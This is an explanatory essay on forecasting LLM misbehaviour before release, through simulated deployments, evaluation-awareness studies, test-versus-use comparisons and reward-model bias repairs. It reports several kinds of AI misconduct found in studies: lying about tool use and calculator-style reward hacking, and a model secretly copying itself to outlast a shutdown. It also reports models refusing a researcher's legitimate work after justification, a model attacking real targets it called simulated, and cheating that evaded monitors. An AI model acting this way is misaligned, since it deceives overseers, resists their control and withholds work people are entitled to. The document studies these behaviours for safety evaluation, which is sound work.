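A live trial measures how often failures occur, but it exposes people to a model before testing is complete. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to get the same information without that exposure.

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and GPT-5.4 is the candidate for release. The evaluators draw users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, after software has removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. They simulate only one reply per conversation, since longer simulations did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

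An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet. The evaluators add anything important to their list and write a grader for each item on it. A grader is a prompt that tells another language model what to look for. The evaluators then freeze the graders, because adjusting them after the release could make a poor forecast look good. The share of simulated replies that a grader flags is the forecast rate for that behaviour. If OpenAI releases the model, the evaluators run the same graders on real conversations with it and compare the two rates.

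The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern what a reply contains or encourages, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern the model's honesty, such as lying about what a tool returned or claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining ChatGPT conversations.

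### How good the forecasts were

A developer may first want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real messages that OpenAI uses as a test because they made earlier models misbehave. Among comparable cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% and Challenging Prompts did so in 54%.

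Those percentages represent 12 of 13 cases for the simulation and 7 of 13 for the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so they predicted no change, but the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Without the three extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of the remaining 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. When small changes are also counted, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. The simulation looks better in all three comparisons, but a few more releases could change the margin considerably.

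In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the predicted and real rates by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 5 in 100,000 and 20 in 100,000 are both wrong by a factor of 2. They report a median error of a factor of 1.5.

That sounds good, but rates often change little from one release to the next, so a developer could also do well by assuming that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues registered in advance the hypothesis that their simulation would beat this assumption for GPT-5.4. They scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the real result, K flagged replies out of N:

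$$L(p)=-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better than last release's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the hypothesis failed. The table shows flagged replies per 100,000 for seven of the categories.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
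| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Common behaviours count most in this score. The simulation gained a lot by predicting that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, but lost slightly more on fabricated facts. Without that category, it would have beaten the old rates on average. One release and 20 categories are too few to show which forecast is better.

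Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was a better forecast than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Part of this advantage is automatic, because the old rate is a bad forecast wherever the rate changes a lot. A developer also can't tell before the release which categories will change most.

The timing of the forecasts also calls for some caution. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They were not significantly better, statistically, than either the last release's rates or estimates based on the hard prompts. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The new forecasts at first clearly beat the hard-prompt estimates, but after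 the team corrected an error that had handicapped those estimates, the advantage was only just significant (p = 0.047). The team does not treat it as confirmed.

### Calculator hacking

ChatGPT's models can use a browser tool to search the web. GPT-5.1 sometimes used this tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched, which OpenAI named calculator hacking. This was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1 in the study.

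OpenAI classes the sham searches as a form of reward hacking, which would mean that they earned reward in training although nobody wanted them. A simulation cannot show which part of the reward was responsible, because it runs the model without the reward function. To find the fault, a developer would still have to score replies with and without the sham search, as with the robots in cell 9.

A simulated deployment can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Williams and colleagues ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have exposed calculator hacking, in which the model does sums in a browser, before the real release. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, but the older conversations did not need to contain an example because ordinary requests were enough to bring it out.

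This is probably the best single argument for the fourth view. But it is only one case, involving a fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about, and they call it limited evidence of what the audit can detect. The behaviour was the only new kind of misalignment they identified in ChatGPT conversations over the whole period, so they had nothing else to test the audit on.

Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who trusted the forecast would have expected the rate to fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0, but it roughly tripled.

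A forecast like this can go wrong because people bring different requests to the new model, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment, so any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from how the simulation ran the model. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the simulation had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

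The researchers suspect that the main problem was using different software from what ChatGPT uses to generate replies, and they have since corrected this. Their explanation is plausible because the behaviour was misuse of a tool. If they are right, the error came from something they could fix, whereas no developer can control what users will ask.

Only later forecasts can show whether the repair worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking in a simulated release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, but this is mildly reassuring at best, given the earlier error. OpenAI also found that it could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with real use, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. The forecasts for that release therefore went without this check, though a major advantage of the method is that anyone with the data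 can check its forecasts.

OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI therefore now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that a distortion common to both cancels out. This would not help if the simulation suppressed a behaviour in only one model.

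### The software around the model

A model without a browser can't hack the calculator in this way. The rate of 35.2 therefore belongs to GPT-5.4 together with ChatGPT's tools, and the same model in another company's product might have a rate of zero. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make the general argument. They write the behaviour B of a deployed system as

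$$B=f(M,S,C)$$

Here M is the model, S is the "scaffolding" around it (its instructions, memory, tools and user interface), and C is the context, including who uses the system and who supervises it. A test of M alone cannot determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

They describe, for example, two medical advice systems built on the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other requires the model to ask for the patient's history, medications and allergies first, and gives no definite answer until it has them. No test of the model alone could distinguish the two systems.

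The example is hypothetical, but Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran an experiment with three leading models and four kinds of scaffolding. One kind explicitly told the model to help users check its answers. With this scaffolding, one model reached the top of the scale for such help, while another did not improve. The experiment had only 180 transcripts, an average of 15 for each combination of model and scaffolding, which is too few to estimate the usual size of such effects well. But it does show that developers can't assume instructions that work with the old model will work with its replacement.

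Results from OpenAI's ChatGPT also suggest that misbehaviour depends on the conditions of deployment, so a forecast holds for a particular product at a particular time. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. Williams and colleagues note that changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions, and to what people asked it, may explain some of this variation.

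Tools cause the most difficulty when the model is an agent that edits files and sends requests over a network. Rebuilding everything such an agent might touch is often impractical, and running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. It had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

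They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. Another model saw a real and a simulated ending for the same task and had to pick the real one. The simulated ending fooled this judge 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A judge that was guessing would be fooled 50% of the time. In the later test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge was fooled 42% of the time. A simulated response can look realistic and still differ from what the real tool would have returned, particularly when the new agent takes a path that the old one never tried and the original conversation is no longer much help.

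### Whether the model takes it for a test

Realistic conditions also matter because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a constructed test will make it look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real conversations, simulated conversations, and constructed tests of alignment and ability.

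The researchers first showed each conversation to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the conversation was a test. The copy labeled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of each group of constructed tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

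A judge may spot a test even when the tested model wasn't thinking about it, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's own reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of the constructed alignment tests, depending on the group. The model reasoned about how overseers would judge it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests. On both measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

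This is strong evidence that replayed conversations look natural to the model. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had also written the earlier replies. In a forecast, the candidate continues conversations in which an older model wrote them, and the comparison does not establish whether the candidate would notice this.

The graders are another weak point because, for many kinds of dishonesty, they read the model's reasoning to judge whether it knew its answer was false. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but also that Astra is less likely to write down incriminating reasoning. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that the graders missed, although Astra also did better on OpenAI's other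 alignment tests.

### Rare failures, first releases and new uses

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Missing it hardly matters if the failure is a wrong date, but even one case of help with a deadly weapon may be too many. OpenAI accepts that severe but rare failures still require stress tests with prompts that people write or select to provoke them.

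Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could sample risky conversations more often and correct for the oversampling, as Uesato and colleagues did with the falling humanoid. This would miss any failure that none of the old conversations can trigger.

Before its first release, a developer has no old conversations to replay. Outside evaluators usually lack them too, because OpenAI and other developers usually cannot share private conversations. One substitute is WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to make public. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 64% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

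That is useful for a new chatbot, which people will probably use much as they used the old ones. It is much less useful when the model can do something new. If a chatbot can now make payments, for example, no earlier conversation contains the instructions people will give it for spending their money. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the method works when a model's abilities change suddenly.

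A developer can let its own staff use the new system first and then replay their conversations. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, using internal work with an early version of the model, but it does not treat the results as a direct measure of safety outside the company. Staff may use a system quite differently from how customers do, so someone still has to imagine the conditions of a new use or define a space of conditions to search.

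## Whether behaviour in a test carries over to use

A robot that starts in cell 9 of the corridor walks right whether an evaluator or a customer put it there. A language model, however, may react to any differences between a test and real work in the wording of a request, the files that come with it or the way the tools respond. So even an evaluator who has imagined the right conditions for a new use can't assume that the model will behave the same way once people use it.

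A constructed test can provoke a fault that would never appear in ordinary use, leading a developer to hold back or retrain a model unnecessarily. The model can also recognise the test and behave better than it will in use. A developer who knows only that a test is artificial therefore can't tell whether its result overstates or understates the model's faults.

### One model, several verdicts

Tests of the same model can give conflicting results, even before anyone compares them with its behaviour in use. In an experiment separate from their work on hackable coding tasks, Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on harmful requests in two forms, one in plain words and one rewritten as a mathematics problem. The reward was wrong only for the mathematical form, where it favoured helpful answers. It penalised answers to the plain form.

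After 60 training steps, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests in mathematical form, up from 8%. The rate rose somewhat for requests written as code, but barely rose for plain requests, stories, or requests that began with "Hypothetically". The small rise for plain requests is unsurprising because training had penalised seriously harmful answers to them. Training had not covered stories or hypotheticals, but a tester who tried both would still have missed the fault in mathematical requests.

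The researchers repeated the training on models that had first learned to follow a constitution, a document with rules such as avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. These models learned the harmful behaviour more slowly than the original model. They gave harmful answers to 60% of mathematical requests after 60 steps, but had about caught up with the original after 120. In a test of honesty, the original model lied more after the training, while the models with a constitution lied hardly more than before. In a test of harmful actions by agents, however, every model got worse, so a developer who had run only the honesty test might have wrongly concluded that the constitution had protected the models.

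Behaviour in conversation predicted behaviour in coding particularly poorly. Before any training on hackable tasks, the models with a constitution cheated less than the original model on short text exercises, such as a thank-you note that a grader scores by counting words like "grateful". They cheated about as often as the original on large software tasks with impossible tests. Training on hackable coding environments then taught them to cheat on coding tasks, but they still cheated only about half as often on the text exercises as the original model did after the same training.

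Khursheed and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing questions about the constitution into the coding training, including some about not gaming a metric. These questions made up about a quarter of each training step, and a judge rewarded answers that followed the rules. The models cheated on coding tasks as much as before. The researchers think that a larger share of such training, or training on tasks with many steps and tools, might have worked better.

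These results come from one fairly small model, and the researchers deliberately made every coding environment hackable. Developers are more likely to reward such hacks by accident, a point for which Khursheed and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The rates may therefore be quite different in commercial models. But the disagreement between tests is a problem for anyone who tests an agent mainly by talking to it, because an agent could do well in conversation without improving at all in its work.

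### Faults that the evaluator provokes

An evaluator looking for misconduct may help cause it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each played a research assistant inside an AI company, with a task such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself.

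The Institute built its tests on Petri, an open-source program in which one language model, the evaluator, plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. The evaluator had instructions to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made a harmless task objectionable. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training the model to solve pupils' homework instead of giving them teaching advice. The tested models sometimes refused to help with the altered task.

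When the researchers removed the pressure to find misalignment, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but the pre-release Opus 4.5 refused slightly more often. So pressure from the evaluator doesn't always exaggerate a fault, and a developer can't assume that the fault will be less common in use than in the test.

The graders also reported faults that weren't there. A language model flagged a small share of the interactions as sabotage, but people who reviewed a sample of these found no sabotage. Usually the model being tested had given a reasonable justification for doing less than the best possible job.

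Some of the refusals carried over to real work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help a researcher at the Institute format the descriptions of the test scenarios, because it objected to research involving deception. It also refused to edit transcripts so that a model under test would report being in deployment. It agreed after the researcher supplied a written justification, but the pre-release Opus 4.5 refused even with the justification. These incidents show that the refusals were not purely a product of the simulation, but two incidents are too few to establish a rate, and both happened at an organisation whose real work closely resembles its tests.

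### Cues from the task and cues from the environment

A model might recognise a test because the environment looks fake, for instance when a tool returns an implausibly tidy answer, or because hardly anyone outside a test would ask for the task. Souly and colleagues separated these cues with three sets of transcripts. The first came from the Institute's own everyday use of Claude Code. For the second, they summarised the tasks in those transcripts and had models do them again in a simulated copy of Claude Code. For the third, they ran the sabotage scenarios in the same simulation. The first two sets contain the same kinds of task in different environments, and the last two contain different tasks in the same environment.

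They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On ordinary tasks, most models did worse than that, and the best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, so the simulated transcripts were hard to tell from real ones. But all the models tested in this way could tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, and in their explanations they often mentioned how sensitive and high-stakes the situation was.

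Better software cannot remove this second kind of cue, as Bayes' rule makes clear:

$$P(\text{test}\mid\text{task})=\frac{P(\text{task}\mid\text{test})\,P(\text{test})}{P(\text{task}\mid\text{test})\,P(\text{test})+P(\text{task}\mid\text{use})\,P(\text{use})}$$

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and a request to change another model's values occurs in one test in 10 but only in one real conversation in 100,000. A model given these figures and such a request should estimate a 91% chance that it is being tested, however realistic the files and tools are. If companies began to give models this kind of work and the request occurred in one real conversation in 1,000, the estimate should drop to about 9%.

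Souly and colleagues conclude that a test represents use reasonably well when both contain the same mix of tasks, because a model that finds a task suspicious in the test should find it equally suspicious in use. This reasoning doesn't help with the tasks that worry evaluators most, because developers often want to know how a model will behave in a high-stakes role before anyone has given it one.

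The researchers also counted how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For the pre-release Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Many of these models went on to do the task and later reasoned as if it were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning, so its result can't be compared with the others.

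### Silence about the test

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) checks its safety tests by looking at how often the model says it is being tested. Beam is the company's first open-weight model. Another language model read Beam's reasoning and answers and flagged any such statements. In most of the safety tests, Beam made them about as often as it did on prompts from WildChat, a public collection of older conversations. The exception was the tests in which a user tries to trick the model into breaking its rules. Beam sometimes pointed out the trick, which Reflection says may be a good thing.

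The comparison is encouraging but indirect. The WildChat prompts come from users of much older chatbots, so they are a weak standard for judging tests of agents. Reflection also warns that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

Other research supports the warning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a gap between internal signs that a model recognised a test and what the model wrote. It also cites a study by Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) that followed the open model OLMo-3 through its training. The model rarely mentioned being tested after the first stage, but did so much more often when it learned from example answers. Such statements declined when it learned from preferences between answers, then increased again with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. A developer who saw only the decline might have attributed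 it to more convincing tests rather than to the change in training.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to print a section sign (§) whenever it recognises a test, and to avoid any words that would reveal this. A grader looking for statements about tests has no reason to notice the symbol, but researchers who know its meaning can count it. They can then check a proposed detector against known cases of silent recognition, though a detector that works on this model might miss recognition that arises naturally in another.

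Some testing procedures also favour conversations in which the model does not mention being tested. Petri lets the evaluator return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again when the model refuses or mentions a test, so Souly and colleagues found fewer such mentions in the final version of each conversation. They acknowledge that the evaluator may sometimes have found a version in which the model was aware of the test but did not show it. Reflection discarded audits of Beam's conduct when the judge thought that Beam had recognised the test. Both practices remove the obvious cases, but neither removes cases in which the model recognises the test and gives no sign of it.

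A model may also behave well in a test because it has not noticed the circumstances that would lead it to misbehave. In one of Reflection's scenarios, the model is given a task and could discover that a permanent shutdown will interrupt it. Beam noticed this and began copying itself to an outside workspace so that a copy could finish the work. It did not disclose the copying, though its reasoning usually acknowledged that this was not allowed. Several other models scored zero for misconduct in this scenario, but in the transcripts that Reflection reviewed, they had never considered copying themselves because they had not noticed that the shutdown would come before they finished. They might score worse if the notice of the shutdown were clearer.

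### What a model does with its suspicion

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Only the last makes a test result misleading, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Aranguri and Bloom (2026) in which models that mentioned a test tended to behave more safely. For one model, Kimi K2.5, they showed that the stated awareness itself raised the refusal rate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also cites an experiment in which models that had learned from documents about how evaluations work got inflated safety scores without ever mentioning a test.

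In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) report that directly altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed how readily models complied with harmful requests. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that recognising a test affects behaviour, because tests that a model recognises may differ from other tests in many ways. It doesn't establish how large the effect is for a particular model and fault.

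A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Khursheed and colleagues cite an incident, described by Anthropic in 2026, in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets, excusing this by arguing that they were simulated. An evaluator who sees a model misbehave in an obvious simulation therefore has to consider whether it would do the same if it believed the consequences were real, and whether it might mistake a real situation for a simulation.

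*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes sycophancy, the tendency to give people what they seem to want, as another reason for bad behaviour in tests. If a model takes the user for a safety researcher, it may produce the striking misconduct that the researcher seems to be looking for. Ordinary users would then see much less of it.

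In some experiments, models behave well when told that they are being monitored and badly when told that they are not. The usual interpretation is scheming, meaning that the model hides its real goals while it is being watched. That interpretation requires the model to believe what the experimenter tells it. Baek and colleagues told several models that they were deployed and talking to real users, then asked whether the conversation was an evaluation. The probability of the answer "evaluation" was still between 15% and 55%, depending on the model and the prompt. It was higher when the prompt imitated the writing of AI researchers, with technical vocabulary and citations. If models suspect a test even when told that they are not being monitored, a schemer should behave well then too, yet the misconduct still occurs.

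Baek and colleagues' argument has gaps. The conversations were evaluations, so a model that said so was right, and asking it whether it was being evaluated may have made it suspicious. They measured suspicion on programming requests, but the misconduct they want to explain occurred in other scenarios. They also concede that a sophisticated schemer might distrust its own cues and misbehave despite them.

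The researchers' analysis of a model's internal features was inconclusive. They fed recorded answers from an earlier study to gpt-oss-20b and measured the activity of features they had linked to different concerns. Features linked to concern about ratings were more active for monitored conversations than for private ones (0.07 against 0.04), but the standard errors were 0.03 and 0.02, about as large as the difference. The activity of features linked to fear of detection hardly differed (0.15 against 0.14). Artificially strengthening either kind of feature made the model respond more to signs of a test, by similar amounts.

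In another experiment, training models to be more sycophantic made most of them better at telling researchers' writing from ordinary users'. The models' misconduct on standard tests barely increased. Baek and colleagues regard this as support for their hypothesis, since awareness of tests rose without any sign of worse goals. The result could also count against the hypothesis, because a more sycophantic model that is better at spotting researchers might be expected to perform for them more. Baek and colleagues state that their results do not rule out scheming.

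### Measuring the same behaviour in tests and in use

Misconduct should be rarer in use than in tests if it is a performance for researchers or a reaction to a pushy evaluator, and more common in use if models conceal it when they recognise a test. Finding out requires measuring the same behaviour in both settings over several releases.

The developer would choose the behaviour, the test and the grader before the first release and then leave them alone. For each release i, she would record the rate of the behaviour in the test, t, and later its rate in use, u. The quantity of interest is the ratio

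$$k_i=\frac{t_i}{u_i}$$

A test can be useful even if faults occur at a different rate in it than in real use. Suppose a fault occurs in 10%, 20% and 5% of test runs for three successive models, and in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.05% of real conversations. The test overstates the rate a hundredfold each time, so the developer can divide the next model's test rate by 100 to get a good forecast of its rate in use. Now suppose a more realistic test gives 0.1% for all three models. That matches the real rate for the first model but misses the doubling and the later fall. With data from only one release, the second test would have looked much better.

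In the few comparisons of test results with real use, some constructed tests predicted behaviour poorly. Behaviour looked worse on OpenAI's questions with missing images and in its simulated conversations about self-harm, but not in trials with real users. Williams and colleagues found that hard prompts predicted changes in use less well than replayed conversations did. These results all come from one company and mostly concern chat. They give reason to doubt that a worse score on a hard test means worse behaviour in ordinary use, but they don't show whether the same is true of agents in high-stakes work.

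Better evidence is hard to get for three reasons. The first is that some faults are rare, which limits this method as it limits replayed conversations. If a fault appears once or not at all in the sample from real use, the developer cannot calculate a meaningful ratio. The method therefore works best for faults common enough to be found after release anyway.

The graders may also catch a different share of cheating from one release to the next, even if nobody edits them. Khursheed and colleagues gave transcripts of cheating to three language-model monitors. On the large software tasks, all three caught a smaller share of hacks when the model had a constitution than when it was the original model, apparently because the models with a constitution cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. If a new release differs in this way, its measured rate of cheating can fall while its real rate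 stays the same.

The third difficulty is that developers try not to release models that fail. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI called off the model's planned October release after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor and a tendency to exceed its authorised tasks. Because these results led OpenAI to cancel the release, they cannot be checked against the model's behaviour in public use. More generally, if only models with good scores reach users, the developer can compare scores with behaviour in use only for those models. Those comparisons cannot show whether models with bad scores would also have behaved badly in use.

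A trial with real consequences but tight limits can supply some of the missing evidence. Reflection, in partnership with Andon Labs, has put Beam in charge of a vending business in the cafeteria of its New York office. Beam sets prices, finds suppliers and deals with customers, while spending caps and human approval of bank transfers limit the damage it can do. The partners count attempts, successful or not, to deceive people or get around the controls. Andon Labs will also turn selected moments of the business into test environments and run Beam and other models through them many times. If Beam behaves differently in the copy of a situation than it did in the original, the choice of task can't explain the difference. However, one office cafeteria will yield few serious temptations, and Beam's customers are employees of the company that built it.

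## Whether repairing a discovered bias removes it

A developer who expects a fault found in a test to occur in use has to repair it and then check the repair. Suppose the designer who rewarded the corridor robot for reaching cell 10 sees it leave the parcel behind when it starts in cell 9. She keeps her reward but deducts 20 points whenever the robot steps from cell 9 into cell 10 while the parcel is still in cell 8. Walking right from cell 9 now earns 0 points and fetching the parcel still earns 18, so the robot fetches it. But if the robot starts in cell 10, it still stays there and earns 20 points. The robot now passes the test that revealed the fault, although the reward is still for reaching cell 10 rather than for fetching the parcel.

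The best evidence on such repairs comes from reward models for language. Researchers have found many reward biases in these models and published dozens of repairs. A reward bias is a single feature, such as the length of an answer, that raises the proxy reward but not the intended reward.

### Changing one attribute of an answer

To test for a bias, an evaluator changes one attribute of an answer and compares the scores of the two versions. Changing only one attribute is hard. For example, a longer answer usually explains more, so it may deserve its higher score. This is much less of a problem in school mathematics, where the evaluator can check whether an answer is right regardless of its length.

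In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in this way, four recent ones and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa. For each mathematics question, they prepared a wrong answer, a right answer of similar length (about 170 to 180 words on average), and a padded version of the right answer averaging 477 words. An unbiased reward model should score the right answer above the wrong one equally often with and without the padding.

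None of the five did. The older model did no better than chance at the original lengths, but it often chose the right answer once that answer was padded. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and scored padded answers lower, sometimes below wrong ones. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, so this bias is probably a side effect of that repair.

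The researchers tested four other attributes:

- **Confidence.** They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. All five models gave wrong answers higher scores when the answers came without this hedge. When the right answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.
- **Order.** They moved the right answer to different places in a list of options. Preferences varied by 2% to 28% with position.
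- **Flattery.** They added a suggested answer to the user's message, using only questions that the reward model got right without one. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases.
- **Style.** They measured how much more likely one language model was to write a given answer than other language models were, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative.

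The evidence on style is weaker than the rest because nobody changed the style of an answer while keeping its content the same. If one language model writes better answers than another, even a sound reward model would tend to favour its style.

### A repair that works for some biases

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases without retraining. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and computes the score from that. To repair the length bias, the researchers averaged the hidden states of padded answers and subtracted the average for concise ones. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction **p** that roughly represents padding. They then removed that direction from the hidden state **h** of every new answer:

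$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h-\alpha\,(\mathbf p^{\top}\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

With α = 1, the score no longer depends on how far the hidden state points towards padding. The repair narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers. A similar repair reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and clearly helped with order in three.

Removing more is not always better. In another test, the researchers labeled answers as "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and checked whether the reward models preferred high confidence for the questions they got right. For one model, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with α = 1, but fell to 0.01 with α = 1.5. For another, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 with α = 0.5 and fell to 0.10 with α = 1. The removed direction evidently contained some information about correctness as well as the bias.

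This problem was worst for flattery. The repair could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with their right ones or causing some other harm. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user and useful signals lie along the same direction. They also expect a bias towards a model's style to be hard to remove, because style is entangled with content.

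Even the successful repairs might have made the reward models worse in general. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with all three repairs together. The results rule out an average loss as large as 5 percentage points, but that is a generous margin, since about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

The most practical check used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. With 64 answers per prompt, the length repair reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04. Four of the five reward models also selected better answers after the repair, as measured by a length-corrected win rate. The benefit therefore extended beyond the test that had revealed the bias. These figures do not measure whether the selected answers became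 more confident or more flattering.

### Finding biases that nobody listed

Changing one attribute works only if the evaluator has thought of that attribute. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, the explainer, to suggest attributes. The explainer takes two answers to the same prompt, along with which one the reward model scored higher, and proposes specific behaviours that might account for the difference.

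The researchers then test each proposal in two directions. One rewrite adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and another removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. They train the explainer to prefer proposals that pass both tests over plausible ones that do not.

After this training, 38% to 48% of the proposals passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. Without such training, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's proposals passed. Even the best explainer's proposals were wrong, or at least unconfirmed, more than half the time, so they are useful as leads if somebody runs the rewrites before acting on them.

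A proposal that passes may still not be a bias. If adding a worked example raises the score, the reward model may be right to prefer the response. The researchers therefore filter out behaviours that seem relevant to quality, which requires them to judge what quality is. The explainer also learned partly from two collections of known reward-hacking patterns, so it started with some idea of what to look for.

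To repair a bias, He and colleagues insert the suspect behaviour into answers that people had rejected, check that the preferred answer is still better, and retrain the reward model on these pairs. They report that this made reward models more robust on tests of reward hacking and largely preserved their general ability to judge answers.

### Changing the strength of a coincidence

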